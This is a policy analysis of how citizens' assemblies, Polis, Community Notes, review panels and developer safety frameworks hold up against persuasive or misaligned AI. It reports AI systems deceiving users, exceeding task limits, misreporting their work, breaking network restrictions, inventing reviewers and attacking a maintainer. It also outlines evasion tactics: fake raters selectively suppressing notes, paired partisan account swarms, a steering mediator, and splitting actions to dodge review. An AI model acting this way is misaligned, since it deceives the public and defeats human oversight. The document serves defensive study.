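Small assemblies can also misrepresent the public by chance. DemocracySpot's *Reflections on the representativeness of citizens’ assemblies and similar innovations* (2023) points out that most assemblies have 70 members or fewer. A simple random sample of 70 people from an evenly divided population could easily have 60% on one side.

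A persuader who can't choose an assembly's members may still be able to influence what they read. If organisers use AI to draft a briefing or suggest witnesses, the AI has that influence before the first session. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in *New report examines risks to the governance of deliberative assemblies*, suggests giving members some say over the agenda and the choice of experts. This is meant to limit the influence of whoever commissions the assembly, but it would also help members find witnesses whom a biased AI had left out.

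### When a majority vote makes errors worse

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed why a group can judge better than its members. Suppose 11 people vote on whether a request is safe, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least six of them are. The chance that exactly *k* members are right is C(11, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 11. Adding this up for *k* from 6 to 11 gives a 75% chance that the majority is right.

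If a persuader lowers each member's accuracy to 45%, the majority is right only 37% of the time, which is worse than any one member. Adding members lowers the majority's accuracy further.

| Chance that each member is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 37% | 16% |

A persuader can sway the group without reaching everyone if several members rely on the same source. Suppose five of the 11 ask the same AI assistant and vote as it advises, while the other six decide independently. If the assistant is also right 60% of the time, each member is as accurate as before, but the majority is right only 62% of the time instead of 75%. When the assistant is wrong, all five are wrong, so the majority is right only if the other six are all right.

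If the assistant deliberately gave the wrong answer on one important question, the majority would be correct only if the six of the 11 members who had never spoken to it were all right. The chance of that is 0.6⁶, or under 5%.

Discussion also makes members' judgements less independent, though it can make members better informed. A body can keep some of that independence and still benefit from discussion by having members write down their views before they talk. It can also restrict outside advice, as courts do. In England and Wales, a juror who researches the case online commits a criminal offence. A similar rule on AI assistants would be hard to enforce over months of meetings, but members of a panel that meets for an afternoon could leave their phones outside.

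### Polis and agreement between groups

Polis is an online tool for finding points of agreement among far more people than could fit in a room. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's, but can't reply to them. Software then groups people by how they voted and highlights where they agree and disagree (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*).

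Taiwan used Polis in 2015, while its government was deciding how to regulate Uber. Participants initially split into supporters and opponents of the company. The tool drew attention to statements that both groups liked, so people proposed more of them, on matters such as safety and insurance. The government was not bound by the results but used them in new rules.

Requiring agreement between groups makes a false consensus harder to create, but it also lets an attacker block a real one by infiltrating a single group. Suppose 80% of people support a statement in both a group of 600 and a group of 400. An attacker could add 400 fake accounts that vote like the smaller group on everything else but oppose this statement. Support in that group would fall to 40%, and the statement would no longer look like common ground. To make an unpopular statement look like common ground, the attacker would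 have to infiltrate both groups. Proof of personhood would make either attack harder.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes applies a similar idea to corrections. Volunteers propose short notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X doesn't simply count the votes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, set out the model that its algorithm fits to all the ratings:

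predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater factor × note factor)

The overall mean reflects how generous raters are in general, and the rater term reflects how generous this rater is. The two factors, one for the rater and one for the note, represent viewpoint. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if the signs differ. The algorithm works out the factors from past ratings without asking anyone's politics, but in practice they closely match left and right. The note term is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for generosity and viewpoint. As a basic rule, X publishes a note if its note term is above 0.4 and its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5.

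In this example the overall mean is 0.17, which is about its real value, and both raters are of average generosity.

| | Prediction for a rater with factor 0.8 | Prediction for a rater with factor −0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan note (note term 0.1, factor 0.8) | 0.91 | −0.37 |
| Widely accepted note (note term 0.5, factor 0) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

X would not publish the partisan note, even though one side would rate it highly. More praise from that side wouldn't help much, because the algorithm can attribute it to shared viewpoint, and it penalises large note terms five times as heavily as large factors. Praise from both sides would raise the note term, because the product of the factors is positive for one side and negative for the other, so viewpoint can't explain why both rate the note highly.

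### Most notes arrive late or never

Notes seem to reduce the spread of a misleading post once they appear, by an average of 62% according to *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024). But half of a post's reposts in the first 36 hours come within 5.75 hours, and only 13.5% of helpful notes appear by then. A note that appeared at 5.75 hours and cut the remaining reposts by 62% would prevent about 31% of the 36-hour total.

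*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes a less favourable analysis by some of the same researchers, which found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Both findings could be right if notes work on the posts that get them but most misleading posts get one too late or not at all. According to figures that Truong and colleagues cite, X published only 8.3% of the notes proposed between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. X has since tried to publish notes faster. A public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, mentions a new scoring method that X began to pilot in November 2025.

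### Fake raters can block a note more easily than publish one

Because notes need support from both sides, each side also has something close to a veto. Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters, some of whom deliberately marked down helpful notes. When about 12% of raters did this to every helpful note, the algorithm published none of them. When about 20% coordinated against notes with one political slant, those notes disappeared while other notes were unaffected. In the most polarised simulations, 5% was enough to suppress at least 90% of the targeted notes.

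The algorithm has a filter that ignores raters who disagree with the final outcome more than a third of the time. The filter failed once there were enough bad raters to change the outcomes. Even with fewer bad raters, an AI system could evade the filter by having its accounts rate honestly most of the time and dishonestly only on the notes that mattered.

These results come from simulations, in which at least 30% of helpful notes went unpublished even without bad raters. Controlling 5% of the real system's raters would also be difficult, because more than 1.1 million people had rated notes by June 2025. But a note can get a verdict after about ten ratings, so a few dozen accounts might be enough to block a single note.

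People have already organized votes against Community Notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a post in a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers, asking them to vote down a note on one of the channel owner's posts on X. X had already published the note, but withdrew it after about a day. The researchers found at least 20 other such requests from this channel and one other. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the campaign worked.

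Publishing a false note would take more preparation. An operator could run two sets of accounts that disagreed for months, one behaving like left-leaning raters and the other like right-leaning raters. If both sets then rated the same false note as helpful, the algorithm would count their agreement as evidence that it was. People could do this too, but maintaining two sets of convincing rating histories would take much less work with an AI swarm.

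### When AI writes the notes

X has allowed AI systems to propose notes since September 2025. Most AI notes now come from one program, the Community Writer, which uses two versions of the Grok model. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that it wrote 52% of the notes rated helpful in June 2026. AI wrote all the helpful notes on 42% of the posts that had any. The researchers built the program and work for X's parent company, but they have published its code.

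Human raters still decide which notes appear, and the rating form labels those written by AI. New AI writers must first pass automatic checks on 50 notes for problems such as broken links and abusive language. After that, their daily limit depends on how raters receive their notes. A writer with a net success rate of 10% can submit 50 a day, and one with 20% can submit 500.

Independent evidence suggests that raters prefer AI notes to human ones. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built their own AI writer and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Raters on the left, right and centre all rated the AI notes higher on average, though the advantage was smallest on the right. X still published a smaller share of the AI notes (13% against 18%), at least partly because the AI writer had to wait for users to flag a post, so its notes collected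 fewer ratings.

But people can rate a note as helpful even if it is inaccurate. An earlier study that Miller and colleagues cite found that 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, though it predates AI writers. The Community Writer learns from past ratings which notes people will approve, so it could become more convincing without becoming more accurate, as chatbots trained on human feedback can.

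A biased writer could also write only accurate notes but correct one party's posts more often than another's. Suppose two parties each publish 100 misleading posts, and the writer drafts good notes for 60 of one party's posts and 30 of the other's. Raters would be right to approve all 90, but readers would see one party corrected twice as often. X's open data would help outsiders discover the imbalance, but they would first have to show that both parties had misled people equally often. Human writers also provide some protection, because 30% of posts with helpful notes have only human-written ones.

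Having people help AI improve its notes has not worked well so far. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), only 1.8% of notes that AI revised in response to users' suggestions reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. Half of the revised notes had five raters or fewer, so many may have failed because too few people rated them.

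### AI as the mediator

AI can also run part of the deliberation. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to write statements that a divided group could accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the UK (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

Each member of a group of about five privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, to choose which statements to show the group. Members ranked these statements, criticised the winner and then voted on revised versions.

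Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and could win bonuses, but they were not professionals. In the main experiments, members of each group also moved closer together in their views. The share of groups in unanimous agreement rose from 23% to 39% in one experiment, while people who only read each other's opinions did not converge.

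A separate test was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people selected to represent the UK population, though it had no expert witnesses. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that any slant in the machine's statements had caused such shifts. However, if a biased mediator had caused a 12-point shift, it would not look suspicious.

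Such a mediator could easily steer a group. Many statements might be acceptable to five people, but members see only the few that the system selects. A misaligned mediator could always select acceptable statements that also suited its own aim. Members would vote freely and might honestly report that nobody had pressured them. A check for bias across many questions could miss a mediator that interfered with only one of them.

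In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest letting members see and correct the predicted rankings. This would reveal a mediator that misrepresented what members wanted, but not one that never drafted the best statement. Letting members add their own statements would help with the second problem.

Checking the mediator becomes harder as the group grows, because nobody can easily compare a summary of 1,000 opinions with the originals. The same paper proposes dividing 1,000 people into 100 groups of ten, finding common ground in each group, then combining the results in two further steps. Ten people can tell whether a statement reflects what they wrote. The paper also warns that participants might misstate their views to influence the result. An AI system controlling many fake participants could do this systematically.

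*Habermolt* (2026) takes automation further by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and writing take more time than most people have. If most of those representatives ran on the same model, a fault in that model would affect both sides of every argument.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with the freedom of discussion that Habermas had in mind. This objection matters even more for a body that approves risky actions, where one member's refusal to agree may be the most valuable contribution.

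### Review bodies between an AI system and an action

A small review body could use several of an assembly's protections when an AI system asks for money, access or permission to change important software. The volunteer maintainer who refused malicious code from AISI's agent reviewed it alone. When there are several reviewers, the outcome depends heavily on the rule for combining their decisions.

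Suppose three reviewers decide independently, and a deceptive request has a 20% chance of persuading each of them, while a sound request has a 90% chance.

| Approval needed from | Deceptive request passes | Sound request passes |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer | 49% | 99.9% |
| Two of the three | 10% | 97% |
| All three | 0.8% | 73% |

Requiring two approvals blocks most deceptive requests and few sound ones. Requiring all three is safer but blocks more than a quarter of sound requests, so it makes sense mainly for irreversible actions.

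These figures assume that the reviewers judge independently. If all three read the same AI-written summary and believe it, they are effectively one reviewer. If there were a 5% chance that one forged document would convince all three, the chance of a deceptive request getting unanimous approval would rise from 0.8% to almost 6%. At least one reviewer should therefore work from the original documents, and each should record a decision before hearing the others'.

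The organisation also has to verify the reviewers' identities, or an agent could invent reviewers, as AISI's agent did. It doesn't have to publish their names. In the matplotlib case, an agent publicly attacked the maintainer who had rejected its work, and it would have had more trouble choosing a target if a panel had rejected the work.

A delay between the request and the decision gives reviewers time to call someone, test a claim or ask an outsider. Waiting alone probably won't undo the persuasion, since more than a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. The delay could backfire if the AI system can keep talking to the reviewers while they wait, so all contact should go through a shared written record.

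Reviewers must also be able to refuse without harming their careers, and their refusals must last. If an AI system could resubmit a rejected request to a new panel of three reviewers each time, and two approvals were enough, its chance of success would rise from 10% on the first attempt to about 67% after ten. Each new panel should see the earlier refusals and their reasons, and the organisation should limit the number of attempts.

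Nobody appears to have tested such a panel against a persuasive AI, so these design choices rest on arithmetic and on experience with human institutions. Researchers could run a trial fairly easily by giving panels a mixture of sound and deceptive requests and comparing their decisions with those of single reviewers.

### The cost in time and coverage

Deliberation is slow. Tessler and colleagues describe how American patients, doctors and other experts redesigned the rules for allocating donated kidneys. The new rules won wide praise but took 20 years to produce. The most serious run in AISI's test lasted 34.5 hours, and a false story on the eve of an election may need only a few hours to have an effect. An assembly can help a country set its policy on such threats beforehand, but it can't respond to one in progress.

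Assemblies also reach few people. Elstub and Khoban report critics' complaints that a citizens' assembly in British Columbia had little influence on the wider public, and that parties and interest groups would put pressure on assemblies with real power. Community Notes covers far more material, but only public posts. Neither would detect an AI assistant that gradually changed its users' views in private.

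Review panels can act faster, but they can't examine everything. If each of three reviewers spends 20 minutes on a request, every request takes an hour of work. An organisation whose AI agents made 1,000 requests a day would need 125 people working eight-hour days. If it sent only the riskiest 1% to a panel, three reviewers could handle the ten requests in less than three and a half hours. A person would have to set the criteria for risk, and the organisation would need to look at related requests together, because an agent that knew the criteria could split one dangerous action into several harmless-looking ones.

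## Checks at AI developers, and what takes the place of sanctions

A review panel can examine only what someone sends it, and nobody sends it the private conversations in which people ask an AI assistant which pension fund to choose or how to vote in a referendum. These conversations involve no fake account, public post or network to find, and only the company that runs the assistant has a record of them all.

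Suppose an assistant compares two equally good funds and recommends one of them 60% of the time. Someone who asks once can't distinguish this from fair advice. Telling 60% from 50% reliably takes about 200 answers, and telling 51% from 50% takes nearly 20,000. The company that runs the assistant could find that many answers in its records. Outsiders could ask the question 200 times, but they would miss a slant that appeared only with certain users or after months of conversation.

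Protection against one's own assistant therefore depends mostly on what the developer tests, and on what anyone can do when those tests miss something.

### Russian propaganda in chatbot answers

When a chatbot repeats a government's propaganda, the chatbot does the persuading but the aim comes from a state, so the case falls between a foreign influence operation and manipulation by an AI system. The best-known example involves the Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, which runs about 150 websites. It mostly republishes Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Danshyna writes in *Don’t ask ChatGPT* that Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, traced the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

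*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports NewsGuard's test of 10 leading chatbots with false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of cases, identified them as disinformation in 48.2% and gave no clear answer in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. Some of the correct answers also cited the misleading sites.

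An ordinary user would probably see such claims much less often, because NewsGuard chose claims it already knew the network had spread, and some of its prompts imitated a person who believed the claim or wanted to promote it. An earlier NewsGuard audit also makes it harder to attribute the chatbots' errors to the network's enormous output. The Independent's *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns* describes nearly 600 prompts about 19 false stories from a different Russian network, which posed as local American news outlets. The chatbots repeated those stories about a third of the time too. The audits used different claims, so they can't show a trend, but the similar results may partly reflect how NewsGuard designs its tests.

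Maxim Alyukov and colleagues (2025) proposed another explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They tested four chatbots and found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning. The references appeared mainly in answers about claims that reliable outlets had barely covered, a gap researchers call a data void.

A chatbot that searches the web is more likely to find a false story when few reliable articles cover the subject. Suppose it picks pages at random. If a subject has 950 reliable articles and 50 copies of a false story, 5% of the pages it picks will contain the false story. If there are only two reliable articles, the same 50 copies will make up about 96%. Real search tools favour trustworthy sites, but this helps less when those sites have published little on the subject.

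The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, also found that the wording of a question affects which sources chatbots cite. In 2025 it asked four chatbots 300 questions about the war in Ukraine. About 18% of the answers cited Russian state-attributed sources, and the share was higher when the question assumed a pro-Russian claim. This figure is not comparable with NewsGuard's because the institute counted citations, not false statements.

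The two explanations are compatible, because a propagandist can deliberately fill a gap, but they suggest different remedies. If the problem is a shortage of reliable coverage, journalists and fact-checkers can help by publishing on obscure claims early. If the chatbot finds the planted pages when it searches, its developer can block the sites. Sadeghi and Blachez refer to data retrieved in this way, while the Alliance for Securing Democracy says the articles also enter the models' training data. Removing them from a trained model would be harder than blocking sites.

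In either case, the planted articles are public, so investigators can find them and trace who published them. If an assistant acquired a slant through a fault in its training, there might be no such articles to find.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the dangers for which it sets a "critical capability level", the point at which a model could contribute to severe harm if the company added no safeguards. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, a model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to result in severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change considerably.

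Google told Axios that its new tests for this ability included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). One result was the study in which Gemini 3 Pro steered people towards an investment fund. Google concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, although in the finance part of the study it had changed far more people's minds than one-sided reading material had.

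That conclusion may be right, since participants risked only a small bonus. But no experiment could settle the question directly because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, researchers can't ethically cause real harm to test whether a model is capable of it. Someone at Google therefore has to judge how an effect measured with small stakes would carry over to large ones.

Google lists manipulation under misuse, but measuring a model's ability to manipulate also helps assess the risk from misalignment, since a misaligned model would have the same ability. The safeguards against misuse may not work against a misaligned model, however. Google's examples include checking who users are and closing their accounts, and neither helps if the model is manipulating the user.

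The framework deals with misalignment separately. The first misalignment threshold concerns whether a model understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a significant loss of human control. An assistant that nudged millions of people towards one opinion might not cross it. Google requires a decision about manipulation risk only before it releases a model outside the company, but its misalignment rules also cover high-risk internal use, where a model might deceive Google's own staff.

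### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of four risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion, but removed the category in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

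OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the fuller explanation. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what people could do without advanced AI. It must also cause immediate harm or harm that nobody can feasibly repair. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI stated that persuasion did not meet the criteria, but did not specify which ones it failed. It added that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and gave as examples its work with C2PA and its support for state laws on content provenance.

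The requirement for immediate or irreparable harm was probably one obstacle. Public opinion usually changes slowly, and a country can sometimes rerun an election. But a single persuaded official could give an AI system access to a power network within minutes. OpenAI covers part of this danger in two research categories, for which it promises to develop better tests. "Long-range autonomy" includes deceiving people into granting access where an attack requires it, and "undermining safeguards" includes deception. These categories affect the safeguards for a release mainly when the model has also reached a high level in a tracked category.

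Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. In his newsletter post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a research category. He had thought that including it was a strength of the framework's first version, partly because other companies' frameworks left it out. Google added its threshold five months later.

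OpenAI's argument has some merit, because a company can't repair public trust by itself, and testing every model against a danger it can't define may take effort away from better-understood risks. But the societal solutions it mentions, such as provenance, add little in a private conversation with an assistant. Google uses similar reasoning when it recommends how well developers should protect a highly manipulative model from theft. It argues against the most costly security measures partly because of the "viability of social defenses against large-scale misuse". Both companies therefore rely on outside safeguards that work mainly against public campaigns.

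### Rules for how a model should behave

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, commits the company not to allow their use for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found these basic commitments unchanged in the version of 29 October 2026.

He also quotes an addition, relevant to AISI's test, under which a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless told otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. Under a rule like this, an agent could not treat deceiving a software maintainer as harmless just because the maintainer might be part of an exercise.

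A model may not follow its developer's written rules. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version of its guidelines, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. In *SpecEval* (2025), outside researchers tested 16 models from six developers and had other models judge whether the answers followed the developers' published rules. GPT-4.1 complied with OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average, but less often with the rule against political manipulation.

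In the main comparison, a model from the same company both wrote and judged the answers. This shows whether a company's rules, model and judge are consistent. It is weaker evidence that the answers were harmless, because a company's models could miss the same harms.

### The EU code and who checks the results

The safety chapter of the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) applies to the most powerful models. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must always assess. The other three are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of control. This code is separate from the EU's code on labelling AI content.

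The code's definition covers attempts to distort people's beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". This includes gatekeepers, whom most measures of influence operations overlook. The definition also mentions long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. Developers must consider a model's own tendencies as well as what users might do with it, so the code addresses manipulation by a misaligned model better than a rule limited to misuse would.

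Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act's underlying duties are binding. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and impose fines as large as those for breaching the labelling rules. The Act's separate ban on harmful manipulation covers techniques that are meant to distort behaviour or have that effect, so a company could break it without intending to manipulate anyone.

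| | What it covers | Who tests | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's framework | Misuse of a highly manipulative model | Google, with outside experts where it sees fit | Google's internal governance bodies |
| OpenAI's framework | Persuasion is not a tracked risk; some deception falls under research categories | OpenAI; the provision for outside capability tests covers tracked risks only | OpenAI's leadership, advised by a safety group and overseen by a board committee |
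| EU code | Manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers | The developer and independent evaluators, with exceptions | The developer, subject to the AI Office's powers |

The code exempts a developer from using independent evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Research on manipulation is young, so few people may be qualified to evaluate it. The code also leaves developers to define much of what counts as an acceptable risk. An independent evaluator might confirm that a company ran its test properly without agreeing that the test measured the right thing.

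Google has published the materials for its manipulation study, so outside researchers can repeat it on any model they can use. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the treatment of participants, but that oversight does not verify Google's conclusion about the threshold.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The announcements on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November did not include a new version.

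### Did sanctions stop Doppelganger?

Governments have more experience responding to foreign operations than testing AI models. They usually respond with exposure, criminal charges and sanctions, which all depend on the people responsible caring about money, travel or reputation.

Doppelganger is a useful test because Western governments and researchers tried nearly all of these tools on it. The Russian campaign began in 2022. It copied the websites of news outlets such as *Le Monde* and *Der Spiegel* and filled the copies with invented articles. EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels research group, exposed it that September. The EU sanctioned two Russian companies behind it, the Social Design Agency and Structura, in July 2023. The United States sanctioned them in March 2024 and seized 32 of the campaign's web domains that September.

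The Doppelganger campaign continued after the EU sanctions. A year later, in July 2024, the German newsroom Correctiv and the digital security group Qurium reported that it was still using servers and services from companies in Europe. The German research group CeMAS found Doppelganger posts on X before Germany's election in February 2025. But Meta reported that the operators had largely stopped linking to copied news sites on its platforms, so constant blocking seems to have changed their methods.

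The sanctions may still have had an effect. Without them, the campaign might have been larger or cheaper to run, but nobody can observe that alternative. But exposure may have helped the operators, because a contractor may be able to use alarming coverage to impress its government. Journalists obtained internal documents from the Social Design Agency in 2024. The political scientist Thomas Rid analysed them in *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024) and found that the agency used Western reports about its work as evidence of success.

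Criminal charges have had similarly limited results. In February 2018 American prosecutors charged 13 Russians and three companies over the Internet Research Agency's activities. None of the 13 has stood trial in the United States. In 2020 Facebook removed accounts promoting Peace Data, a supposed news site that Facebook linked to people from the agency's past operations. The site had hired real freelance journalists who didn't know who was behind it, much as Dark Clark later hired researchers.

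None of these penalties would affect a misaligned model directly, but governments can punish its developer, which has assets, customers and a reputation. Fines under the AI Act work this way. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that Florida's attorney general has requested another such measure, a court order that would prevent OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. These measures give the developer a reason to control its model, if it can.

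### The model OpenAI decided not to release

A developer can withdraw its own model, retrain it or cut off its access to tools and networks, options that governments don't have against a foreign state. OpenAI took the first option in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October, but shelved the release over safety concerns. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, exceeded the limits of its tasks without asking, and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on reporting its work to users.

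The model was also less likely to stop before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Customers would value that improvement. Jain said it is difficult to balance a model's persistence through obstacles with keeping it within its permissions.

OpenAI's decision shows that a company will sometimes forgo a planned release partly because a model deceives its users. It is weaker evidence that companies would withhold a persuasive model. The model reportedly deceived users about its own work, and nothing in the accounts suggests that it tried to change anyone's political views. OpenAI also ran the tests itself, so outsiders might never have learned of the results if the company had judged them acceptable.

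Although OpenAI shelved the release, Engadget reports that it will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, investigate the cause of the problem and retrain the model with rewards for correct behaviour. Retraining can succeed, but it requires a reliable way to measure honesty. If evaluators reward reports that merely look honest, the model may learn to write more convincing reports instead of more accurate ones. Less than a month after the decision, OpenAI published a safety document for another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra, but that release doesn't show whether OpenAI has solved the problem it found in Astra.

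Cutting an AI system's access to tools or networks is faster than retraining it. Digital Trends reports that after an agent got through a gap in network restrictions, OpenAI stopped the affected training run and temporarily halted work involving tools for its most capable systems. Cutting access can prevent an agent from writing to strangers, but it would do little about an assistant that persuades people through conversation alone, because conversation is the service it provides.

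### Copied models and popular products

Withdrawal works only if one organisation controls every copy. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download and run them, and the developer can't recall them. An unintended release has the same effect. In early 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted the weights on a public forum. Meta asked for some copies to be taken down, but it couldn't retrieve the ones people had already saved.

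Google acknowledges that releasing a model's weights may allow people to remove its safeguards, but its framework permits an open release if the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. The framework also lets Google consider whether other companies' models are equally capable and less well protected, in which case its own release would add little danger. That is reasonable for one decision, but if several companies reason this way, each can point to the others, and overall protection may fall. OpenAI's framework allows a similar adjustment, though the company promises to announce it publicly and remain more protective than its competitor.

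Commercial incentives can make a developer slow to notice a problem. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI later said that some expert testers had felt something was slightly wrong, but that users in a small trial seemed to like the update, and the company had released it.

The quick reversal shows that withdrawal can work well when a fault is obvious and embarrassing. A subtler fault might have survived, because the company's own measure of user satisfaction was favourable. A company can also find it hard to withdraw a popular model, as OpenAI did that August when users successfully demanded the return of GPT-4o. A regulator could order a company to withdraw a product that its users love, but would have to show harm that many of those users would deny.

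### Owners who steer their own model

A company might also deliberately make its assistant favour certain views. The model would then be doing what its developer intended, so it would not be misaligned in the sense used here, but the user's experience could be the same.

In May 2025 Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions and started publishing those instructions. Two months later, users noticed that a new version sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said the model had inferred that it should agree with the company or its owner, and changed the instructions again. According to xAI, neither incident resulted from a management decision, but outsiders had little means of checking this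 without access to the company's internal records.

OpenAI has promised never to use hidden standing instructions to compromise objectivity intentionally in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Publishing the instructions would make this promise easier to verify, but a slant can also come from training. In its framework, Google considers misuse by its own employees and concludes that background checks and access restrictions are sufficient for now. Those controls are designed for employees who break the company's rules, and they offer less protection if the company's leaders order the misuse.

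Foreign-influence laws may not help either, because an AI assistant's owner is often a domestic company with a right to express political views. Exposing an assistant's political slant has a better chance of working than exposure did against Doppelganger, since a company that sells an assistant needs customers to trust it. But exposure can fail if the customers agree with the slant.

### Mistaking a rogue system for a state

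Each response depends on knowing what kind of attacker is responsible. If a government blames a foreign state for the actions of a misaligned model, it may damage relations with that state while the model keeps running. If it blames a model for a state's campaign, the developer may withdraw a useful product, and the operators can switch to another model.

OpenAI's agents caused an attribution problem in July 2026, although it involved a break-in rather than persuasion. They attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI could examine its agents' records, which a victim of such an attack doesn't have.

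Behaviour alone is a poor guide to whether a rogue AI system is running a campaign. Suppose that 5 of every 100 unexplained campaigns came from rogue systems, and that activity around the clock was three times as common in those as in campaigns run by people. A campaign active around the clock would have only about a 14% chance of coming from a rogue system. Such activity will become weaker evidence as more states automate their operations.

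The uncertainty also lets a government claim that an AI system acted without orders, or a company suggest that foreign hackers tampered with its model. Before assigning blame in public, governments could reduce the risk of error by asking AI companies to search their records. If an account on a commercial service is involved, the company can close it immediately, whoever is behind it. But if the messages came from an open model on a private computer, no AI company has a record of them, and whoever was responsible may remain unidentified, as Jia Tan has.
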